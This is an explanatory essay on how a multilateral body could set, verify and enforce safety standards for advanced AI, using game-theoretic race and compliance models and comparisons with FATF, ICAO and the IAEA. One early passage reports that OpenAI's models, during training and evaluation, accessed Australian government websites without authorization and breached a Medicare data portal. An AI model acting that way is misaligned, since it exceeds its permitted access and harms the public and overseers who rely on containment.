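# Setting and enforcing international standards for advanced AI: how a multilateral organisation could do it

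## What the organisation would do, and why national rules may not suffice

An international standards organisation for advanced AI would let states agree on safety requirements for the most capable AI systems, check whether governments and companies meet them, and decide what happens when they do not. No organisation with that mandate exists as of December 2026, but the literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions of various kinds. Many borrow from bodies that do comparable work in other fields, such as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes safety standards for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites.

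States might want such a body because developers can avoid national rules by moving, and AI systems can be used across borders. Suppose that states A and B require developers to test every new AI system for dangerous abilities before release, and state C does not. Testing takes two months and costs money, and some systems fail. A developer in A can therefore gain by moving to C, and a developer already in C can reach customers two months before its rivals in A and B. Customers in A and B can use C's system over the internet, or download it if the developer publishes it. If a criminal uses the system to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may well be in A. Companies in A will soon tell their legislators, with some justification, that the testing rule has protected nobody and driven work abroad.

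*Advanced AI systems* are highly capable, general-purpose systems at or near the current frontier. A and B may share only a *norm*, an expectation of conduct such as "developers test before they release". A norm need not be written down and may be impossible to measure. A *standard* is a written requirement specific enough for an assessor to judge whether someone has met it. A testing standard would specify the abilities to test, the test conditions, the deadline and who receives the results.

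*Monitoring* is the regular collection of information about whether the parties meet the standards, for example through a yearly questionnaire to regulators. *Verification* goes further by testing a party's declaration against evidence that the party does not fully control, as when an inspector compares a company's account of its computer use with the electricity supplier's records. *Enforcement* means the consequences that follow a finding of non-compliance, from bad publicity to the loss of a market. In the example, C is *undercutting* the others because it gains a competitive advantage by applying weaker rules than they have agreed. The organisation could be *intergovernmental*, with states as its only members, or *multi-stakeholder*, with companies, researchers and civil society groups sharing in its decisions.

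### The proposal of 2023

The outline of the organisation comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose eleven authors came from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had earlier proposed an international AI forum that would start with little formality and non-binding instruments, a plan summarised in *International AI Institutions*. Ho and colleagues gave more detail about what a body would do. They described four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, a partnership to spread access to AI, a joint safety research project, and an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", which would make the rules.

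Ho and colleagues group four functions under rule-making and enforcement. An organisation can set norms and standards. It can support their implementation, for instance by helping a small country build a regulator. It can monitor compliance through audits, evaluations, certificates or licences. It can also control inputs by managing or tracking models, data and *compute*, the processing capacity developers use to train or run AI systems. Ho and colleagues are confident about standards and implementation support, but say only that the organisation might also monitor compliance. They are warier still about controlling inputs, because the same chips have harmless uses.

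These functions serve two objectives, which require different powers. The first is to spread and harmonise regulation. A common standard spares each national regulator the work of finding out which tests matter, puts pressure on laggards, and makes later agreements easier. Ho and colleagues give monitoring no role in harmonisation, and the simple case shows why. If C's rules differ from A's by accident, or because C has no experts, a good published standard and some help will bring them together. But a published standard changes little when C profits from the difference, and their second objective, monitoring compliance, addresses that situation. Lewis Ho's own summary, Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, names economic competition as one source of the incentive to undercut.

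The least intrusive way to monitor compliance is for states or developers to report on themselves, as states do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization go further and examine whether a jurisdiction has adopted the right rules, and in some cases whether it applies them. The most intrusive option is to detect large data centres and send inspectors into them, which Ho and colleagues compare in part with the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. More intrusive monitoring yields better evidence but makes agreement harder to reach. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", though they allow that great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

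They also name three difficulties, all of which remain. The first is speed. International standard-setting is slow and AI develops quickly, so the organisation might have to rely on faster expert bodies, or let a small group of frontier states deal with urgent risks and bring in the rest later. A small group can decide faster, but states that had no part in writing the rules may be harder to enlist afterwards. The second is participation, since the organisation has no effect on states that ignore its standards and refuse its monitors. The third is scope. Billions of people use AI, and most of that use is harmless. A model that was at the frontier a year ago is now outdated and widely available, so a fixed line between what to govern and what to leave alone soon goes out of date.

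### The case for an international body

The oldest argument that national rules may not suffice is that harm can cross borders, and 2026 provided a concrete example. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the models broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but did not reach individuals' medical records. The prime minister said the government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened.

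The damage was modest, but the timing matters more because the models were working inside the company when they caused it. Pre-release testing laws, the usual national remedy, apply too late for this kind of accident. Australia could ban the sale of untested systems, but the ban would not cover what a foreign developer does during training. Only the state where the developer works can readily impose containment rules at that stage, and no international rule on AI incidents obliged anyone to warn Australia promptly.

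Many scientists drew the same conclusion. An open letter signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others asks for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Bengio had told the UN Security Council in September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. At the same meeting (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked for international cooperation on common standards for measuring capabilities, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked for cooperation on systems of evaluation and verification. Companies that expect regulation have an interest in a single set of rules, so their support is weaker evidence of the need for international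 rules than it looks.

Competitive pressure is another reason national rules may not suffice, and opponents of international rules cite the same pressure. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports his repeated argument that such governance could hold his country back in its race with China. That is a reason not to accept limits alone, but a much weaker reason to reject limits that bind both sides, provided each can see that the other is keeping them. A national law cannot provide that assurance, because a government has little reason to trust what a rival's regulator says about the rival's own companies. An outside body with access to those companies might be able to provide it.

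Duplicated rules provide a more modest argument for an international organisation. A developer that sells in thirty countries may face thirty definitions of a serious incident and as many test procedures. Ho and colleagues feared that developers would withhold their systems from countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules. But states do not always need a common organisation to have common rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that states recognise one another's standards and review them periodically. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Agreements like these would probably be enough if duplication were the only problem.

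### The case against needing one

National law is the most serious alternative. The United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, cited by Tanner and colleagues. The two governments could thus put most of that capacity under binding rules without founding a new organisation. Rules can also have effects outside the jurisdiction that makes them. *International AI Institutions* refers to a "Brussels Effect", in which requirements for selling in the European Union spill over into other jurisdictions, and to export controls on chips, which let a few supplier countries influence what everyone else can build. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

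Governments have done less than they could. The American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and it expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement. The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months. The concentration of computing power also has a drawback, because a state that hosts almost none of it has no say over the rules that matter most to its safety.

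Liability law avoids the problem of speed because nobody has to write a technical standard in advance. A court decides afterwards whether the developer took reasonable care, and the prospect of paying damages makes developers careful in ways that no regulator would have thought of. This works well for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for a company to pay for, but badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or for a victim who must sue in a foreign court. Nine governments and nine companies acknowledged part of this weakness on 9 November in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in which the policy makers recognised a need for legal frameworks to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

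Industry has the experts and can also govern itself. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation, though he says it leaves questions open. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies want a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA works under a federal regulator, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. The White House accord, by contrast, has no formal enforcement mechanism, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

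A could also rely on technical defences. If it can secure its own hospitals, C's carelessness does it little harm, and A can leave C alone. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign their letter, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, which engineers can fix. Ho and colleagues accept this logic, arguing that the organisation may be valuable if both the risks are global and countries' own defences fall short. Defences may hold against much ordinary cybercrime, but they look weaker against biological weapons, because a country cannot fix its population's vulnerability to disease the way it patches a server.

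Some critics accept that international oversight is needed but doubt that it is feasible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but that there is nothing equivalent to check for AI capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms, such as on-chip metering, that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) records a political objection: the key states agreed on the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but they do not agree on AI. These objections are strongest against inspection and much weaker against a body that writes standards and examines national regulators, because that work is mostly paperwork and interviews.

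However, none of the alternatives gives rival states trustworthy information about what happens in each other's laboratories, or gives third countries a say over training abroad. The case for an international body is strongest where states need that information or that say, and weakest where the only complaint is that rules differ between countries.

### What exists in December 2026

Several bodies already do parts of the work. A UN scientific panel of 40 members assesses the evidence, though its co-chairs declined to recommend policy. A UN dialogue includes all 193 member states but has a mandate to meet only once more. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC write technical standards that are not binding by themselves. The G7's Hiroshima process has a reporting framework, which is at the mild end of the monitoring scale. An American government centre has agreements with five developers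 to test models before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, but the US government had blocked American laboratories from giving it early access until 11 October, Reuters reported, so Britain's early testing of those laboratories' models depended on American permission. Governments control inputs through national export controls on chips, which restrict who may buy them but do not check whether the buyer is careful.

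Nobody has the authority to set a safety standard for advanced AI that binds both the United States and China. Nobody may formally find a state in breach, or act on behalf of other states to audit a national AI regulator or enter a data centre to check a developer's declaration. The Paris signatories promised common evaluation methods and better incident sharing, but the text on Government.nl leaves oversight with national authorities and commits the signatories only to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help.

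In September a group of leaders asked UN members to explore an international institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when capabilities cross agreed thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By 22 September the leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were among those that had not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States also plans to press other G20 members to oppose new oversight bodies, according to a White House official quoted in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Xi Jinping called for safety cooperation and human control of AI at the Shenzhen talks (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for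 safety cooperation*, 2026), but this falls well short of agreeing to admit inspectors.

### The order of the work

Anyone building the organisation would first have to work out which states would gain by undercutting which rules, because that determines how much monitoring the rules need. The next step would be to choose the founding members and the legal form, since a treaty among many states and a club of a few can do different things. The members would have to turn norms into standards that an assessor can check, and keep revising them as the technology changes. The organisation could then audit national regulators against those standards and, where audits are not enough, verify what happens inside companies and data centres. States will refuse such verification unless inspectors can check what was agreed without obtaining commercial and military secrets.

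Someone must have the power to decide from the evidence whether a state has complied, under a procedure that the state cannot simply block. States also need reasons to join and stay, and members need responses to violations that leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Last, the organisation has to find out whether it has made AI development safer, which is harder than counting signatories.

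## Working out when states would undercut the rules

Suppose states A and B require developers to run certain tests, but state C lets them skip those tests. How the organisation should respond depends on C's reasons. If C's rules differ only by accident, a common text is enough. If C gains from lax rules however carefully the others behave, only a penalty will get it to change its rules. C may also be willing to test but suspect that A and B secretly skip tests themselves, in which case it needs evidence of whether they do.

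Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a simple model for each situation. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

### Three incentive problems

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each state does better by undercutting the rules, whatever the other does, but if both undercut them, both end up worse off than if both had complied. *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) gives the payoffs used here for the original story of two suspects deciding whether to inform on each other.

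| | B complies | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A undercuts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by undercutting and 3 by complying. If B undercuts, A gets 1 by undercutting and 0 by complying. A therefore undercuts, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 instead of 3. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Better information does not help, because A would undercut even if it were certain that B would comply. The organisation has to penalise undercutting. With these numbers, an expected penalty of more than 2 makes compliance A's best choice whatever B does.

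A *stag hunt*, or assurance game, is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that global AI competition is more like a stag hunt than a race.

| | B complies | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A undercuts** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to comply if B complies, and to undercut if B undercuts. Mutual compliance and mutual undercutting are both equilibria, so mistrust alone can keep two well-meaning states in the worse one. If A puts the probability that B complies at p, complying earns A 4p on average and undercutting earns it 3p + 2(1 − p), so complying is better once p exceeds two-thirds. The organisation has to supply credible information that raises each state's confidence in the other's compliance above that threshold.

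In *pure coordination*, the states only need to make the same choice. Suppose A and B must choose between two forms for reporting AI incidents, and neither cares which one they use.

| | B uses form 1 | B uses form 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses form 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses form 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A common text is enough here because no state gains by departing from it, even though each usually prefers the form it already uses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. They may argue about where to go, but once they have chosen, neither has a reason to leave.

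The organisation can tell the games apart by asking, for each rule, whether a state would still break it if it were certain that every other state was keeping it. The answer can differ between rules in the same treaty. A state has little to gain from using its own definition of "serious incident". It may be happy to secure its laboratories properly if its rivals do. But a state is most tempted to break a limit on how capable a system may become when every other state obeys it.

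### The compliance condition

If a state would cheat on honest partners, the organisation needs to know how large a penalty would deter it. Suppose cheating adds g to the state's payoff in each period, say a year. Inspectors detect the cheating with probability d per period, and once they do, the state loses s in every later period. The state values a payoff in the next period at δ (delta) times the same payoff today, so a patient state has a δ close to 1.

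A state that cheats once gains g immediately. If inspectors catch it, it loses s in the next period, which is worth δs today, then s again in the period after, worth δ²s, and so on. These losses add up to δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying by the chance of detection gives the expected loss, so compliance pays when

g ≤ δ·d·s/(1 − δ).

This inequality is the *compliance condition*. It also applies to a state that plans to go on cheating until inspectors catch it. Let V be the value of that plan relative to complying. The state gains g now, and in the next period it either faces the same prospect again or starts losing s each period, so V = g + δ(1 − d)V − δds/(1 − δ). V is positive only when the inequality fails.

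If a state gains g = 10 from undercutting the rules and the detection rate is d = 0.2, the penalty must be at least 10 × 0.1/(0.9 × 0.2), or about 5.6 per period, when the discount factor δ is 0.9. When δ is 0.5, the penalty must be at least 50 per period. The table also covers two other detection rates.

| Chance of detection per period | Penalty needed at δ = 0.9 | Penalty needed at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
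| 0.1 | 11.1 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 20 |

Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed, so good inspectors can make up for weak sanctions, and vice versa. Impatience is harder to offset. A government that expects to lose the next election, or expects the race to be over in two years, gives little weight to sanctions that would take effect in year five. Sanctions also tend to lapse. If the penalty lasts only three periods, the amount needed to deter the patient state (δ = 0.9) rises from 5.6 to about 20.5 per period.

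The formula assumes that the others can still punish the cheat after they have caught it. A state will doubt this if it believes AI could give it a decisive lead, meaning one so large that rivals can no longer constrain it. Suppose it thinks that cheating brings a 5 per cent chance of such a lead, that the lead is worth 1,000, and that a winner pays no penalties. Its expected gain from cheating rises from 10 to 60, and the penalty now counts only in the 95 per cent of cases where it fails to win. At δ = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the penalty needed rises from 5.6 to about 35, and at δ = 0.5 to more than 300. A trade restriction that would deter ordinary cheating is far too small to deter this state. The belief has this effect even if it is false. An article from the Lowy Institute uses the phrase "suicide region" for the extreme case, in which both Washington and Beijing think the technology unsafe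 but fear even more that the other will get it first.

The condition also treats g, d and s as known, although a government can only guess how good the inspectors are. It assumes that members will impose the penalty even when doing so hurts them too. It leaves out false accusations, which weaken deterrence because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability 0.1 per period, only the difference between 0.2 and 0.1 deters cheating, and the penalty needed more than doubles. The condition also leaves out the danger that makes AI rules worth having, which is central to race models, because a state whose cheating causes a catastrophe suffers along with everyone else.

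### What makes a race dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest widely used model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

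In this model, the danger is lower when teams have less enmity or when skill counts for more than corner-cutting (a large μ). More teams usually increase it. More information about capabilities can also increase it, a result Armstrong and colleagues called surprising. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving enmity lowers the 42 per cent to about 23 per cent.

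This is awkward for an organisation whose main product is information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the result depends on the older model's assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model luck also plays a part, and they vary how much through a quantity they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is high, a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and when it is low, the weaker state may well win. Greater decisiveness generally means greater danger, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

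In the model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close start cutting corners. When decisiveness is low, the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy. When decisiveness is high, the second effect is stronger and secrecy is safer. With one set of values for enmity and capability, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, on a scale that starts at zero and has no upper limit.

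Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production without proving it, and the United States, believing itself behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, did start a race. These examples show how the mechanism could work, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it. When they wrote, they could cite experts who placed human-level AI decades away. They expect decisiveness to rise as the route to a technology becomes clearer, so the case in which openness backfires deserves more attention in 2026 than it did then.

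In both models, states choose their safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment, which changes the role of information. Safety research advances at a steady speed v, a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or *pace*, which means keeping level with safety research.

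The outcome depends on the rate at which disaster would strike if both raced, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an "effective hazard".

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − v)α | Pacing, but not a race by both firms at all times |

The middle row is a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a hazard of 0.9, at which both firms would prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going. In the top row the firms themselves prefer racing, because the model includes only their lost profits and excludes the harm to everyone else. A government that cares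 about the public could want restraint there even though no developer would choose it.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. In the middle range, and with a low enough ceiling on the risk, pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than a certain length. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay. Their model covers firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

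Openness about members' capabilities is therefore useful when rivals can respond to a breach, but it does harm if it only shows them how close the contest is. An organisation could try to keep the benefit and avoid the harm by having inspectors measure each member's capability but report only whether it is within the agreed limit.

### Which game the models find

Recent models disagree about whether a state would gain by defecting while its rival cooperates. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each side a payoff of 5 if neither races and only 3 to a side that races alone, which removes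 the temptation to cheat on a restrained rival. In both models, the conclusion follows from payoffs that the modeller chose rather than measured.

Roussel and colleagues' model is more useful here because it can produce either game. Two states each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. They set the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if the winner raced, based loosely on surveys of researchers. The key quantity is C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

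For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. If C is below about 1.6, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they face a stag hunt, in which each pauses if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting then gives a state less of an advantage. Whether the organisation needs sanctions or only inspectors can therefore depend on how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be.

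The gap between the rivals also matters. Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to race is strongest when two states are evenly matched. An essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. The formulas support the essay on one point. Equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 1.6, but if one state has a 73 per cent chance of winning, the other will pause only when C reaches about 2.8, because a state that expects to lose has less to lose by racing.

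The model has only two players, who agree on C and move once. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players.

### Is restraint rational for the United States and China?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If this is right, the organisation could rely mostly on reassurance. But each state can choose only its own restraint, and whether that is rational depends on several premises that any argument of this kind needs.

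One premise is that both governments rank a joint slowdown above winning the race alone. The best reason to think so is that an uncontrolled system would threaten its maker as well as everyone else. Roussel and colleagues add that fear of such a system has been rising, citing open letters, polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, and the American order of June 2026 expressly avoided licensing. Neither government has published anything like an estimate of C, and the premise could hold for only one of them.

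Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. This is the logic of the stag hunt, in which it is also rational for a state to race if it expects the other to race. Wagman thinks a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. President Trump's objections to global governance suggest that confidence in mutual restraint is missing.

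The argument also requires that outsiders can check what developers do, because confidence depends on evidence. In their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly maintain that states can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified and independently audited. The section on checking developers and data centres covers how far this is technically possible. Fudenberg and Koh's result on delay adds the demanding requirement that checks be fast as well as accurate, because slow checks may still leave a cheat enough time to build a lead.

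The terms must be acceptable to the state that is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. The 2.8 threshold in the example above supports the same conclusion. A threat would make refusing less attractive, but the leader could also make second place less frightening. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that rivals who see American AI as a severe threat may take extreme preventive action, and suggest that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI against them. In terms of the compliance condition, this reduces what a rival thinks it must win to be safe. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares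 others, though whether it works depends on the gap between the two states.

Finally, the argument treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that this is a simplification and point to the four-year American presidential cycle, which rewards short-term choices. A country's long-term interest may correspond to a δ of 0.9 while its leaders act as though δ were 0.5.

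Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore most convincing as a conditional claim. Restraint is rational for both governments if both fear a catastrophe enough and each can promptly see that the other is holding back. An organisation could help each government see what the other is doing, but it has much less influence over how much they fear a catastrophe.

### The slowdown commitments of September 2026

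Developers' actions in September 2026 offer some evidence about which game they are playing. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, treated the leaders' statements as "new commitments" in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

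One would expect this in a stag hunt, where each company would rather slow down if it could be sure the others would too, but also in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that intends to keep racing has good reason to want its rivals to slow, and it gives up almost nothing by calling for a general slowdown. Critics of government intervention, whom Fudenberg and Koh also cite, see a further motive, since rules could protect the leading firms from newcomers. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* how the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

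A company would give more informative evidence by doing something that is worthwhile only if it means what it says. For example, it could admit outside evaluators who can report a breach, which would reduce an honest company's secrecy somewhat but ruin a dishonest company's plan to cheat. Slowing down alone for a few months would be a stronger signal, although Fudenberg and Koh's example shows why even a sincere company might refuse.

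Governments also have different incentives from companies. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but their public positions in Shenzhen in November were still far apart. American developers might want a joint slowdown while their government still regards China as a rival to beat.

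The organisation will probably have to begin without knowing whether states would keep a rule if others did or break it anyway. Preparing penalties for states that needed only reassurance wastes some effort and goodwill, but offering only reassurance to a state determined to cheat is worse, because honest members fall behind and may leave. Early inspection helps in either case, since it reassures willing states and raises the chance of catching the others. Where a state would break a rule even if the others kept it, members should agree on penalties before any state has a lead large enough to ignore them.

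## Choosing founders, members and legal form

Before members can agree on penalties, the organisation's founders have to decide whom the rules bind, which states join at the start, and what legal form the body takes. These choices constrain one another. For example, a joint statement is enough to start an organisation that only publishes reports on national regulators, but one whose inspectors may enter data centres needs binding legal powers.

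### Whom the rules bind

The standards could apply to models, firms or states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recommends applying them to states. Under its plan, called *jurisdictional certification*, an International AI Organization would certify that a country's regulatory system meets the standard, and the country's own regulator would regulate the firms. The idea comes from bodies such as ICAO, which audits governments and leaves them to regulate the airlines.

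Certifying models or firms instead would have drawbacks. Certifying every model would check the source of the danger most directly, but developers revise their models constantly, and an international body would need close access to each one. Certifying firms works in forestry, where more than forty bodies audit companies against the Forest Stewardship Council's rules. Companies take part because certified wood can fetch a higher price, and a company that drops out does limited harm. But an AI developer that dropped out might be the one it was most important to cover.

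Under jurisdictional certification, the organisation writes minimum standards together with national regulators, companies and academics. Each state puts them into its own law and gives a regulator the powers and staff to apply them. The organisation then examines the law and the state's ability to enforce it, and grants or refuses a certificate. Other members use their own laws to penalise uncertified states, mainly by restricting trade with them, while the organisation itself never fines companies.

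Trager and colleagues also sketch the domestic rules a state might have to adopt. The state would license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Before using more than, say, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, a firm would have to describe its data and hardware to the regulator. A data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would have to account for them, guard against theft and refuse to serve unlicensed firms. Both figures date from 2023 and are far below what frontier developers use now.

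The licences overlap, which helps when a developer and its chips are in different countries. An unlicensed firm in state C cannot escape the rules by renting chips in state B, because B's data centres are not allowed to serve it. The firm can still build its own data centre in C, and then only trade restrictions or chip export controls would affect it.

Small states may not be able to afford a regulator with the right skills. Trager and colleagues would let them ask the organisation to monitor their firms, while the states kept the power to punish. They cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's inspections to those of an elevator company, which are more credible than inspections by the building's owner. But the comparison also counts against jurisdictional certification, because an American regulator vouching for American developers is in much the same position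 as the owner.

Certifying states instead of firms saves less work in AI than in aviation, because only a few firms develop frontier models, whereas ICAO, with 193 member states, would otherwise have to deal with a huge number of airlines. The better argument for certifying states is secrecy, since foreign inspectors would not normally see how a leading firm builds its systems. However, rival governments would have to trust an audit of the regulator instead of an inspection of the developer.

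The plan also assumes that leading states will regulate at home. In 2023, Trager and colleagues thought that licensing, or something close to it, was likely to emerge. The American order of June 2026 expressly avoids licensing, so an auditor applying the standards they sketched would probably have to refuse the United States a certificate. Their proposal allows states to meet the standards by other means, and the founders would need to use that flexibility if they want the United States as a member.

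### Why the proposal leaves out military AI

The proposal covers only civilian AI, meaning all systems except those that states build under their direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues point out that private companies lead the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, against about $3 billion from the federal government. They also considered civilian rules already feasible, whereas arms control tends to be slow and often fails. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a related reason: states tend to see military competition as zero-sum, but may each gain from civilian regulation.

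Trager and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to exempting military AI: militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, states may compete more fiercely than firms, and a state that is behind may have the strongest reason to cut corners. The boundary between military and civilian AI is also hard to draw. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes armed forces that increasingly rely on the same cloud computing, models and researchers as everyone else. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) criticises the EU's AI Act for a similar military exemption. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that such exemptions recur across the countries it covers, where defence often has separate, unpublished rules.

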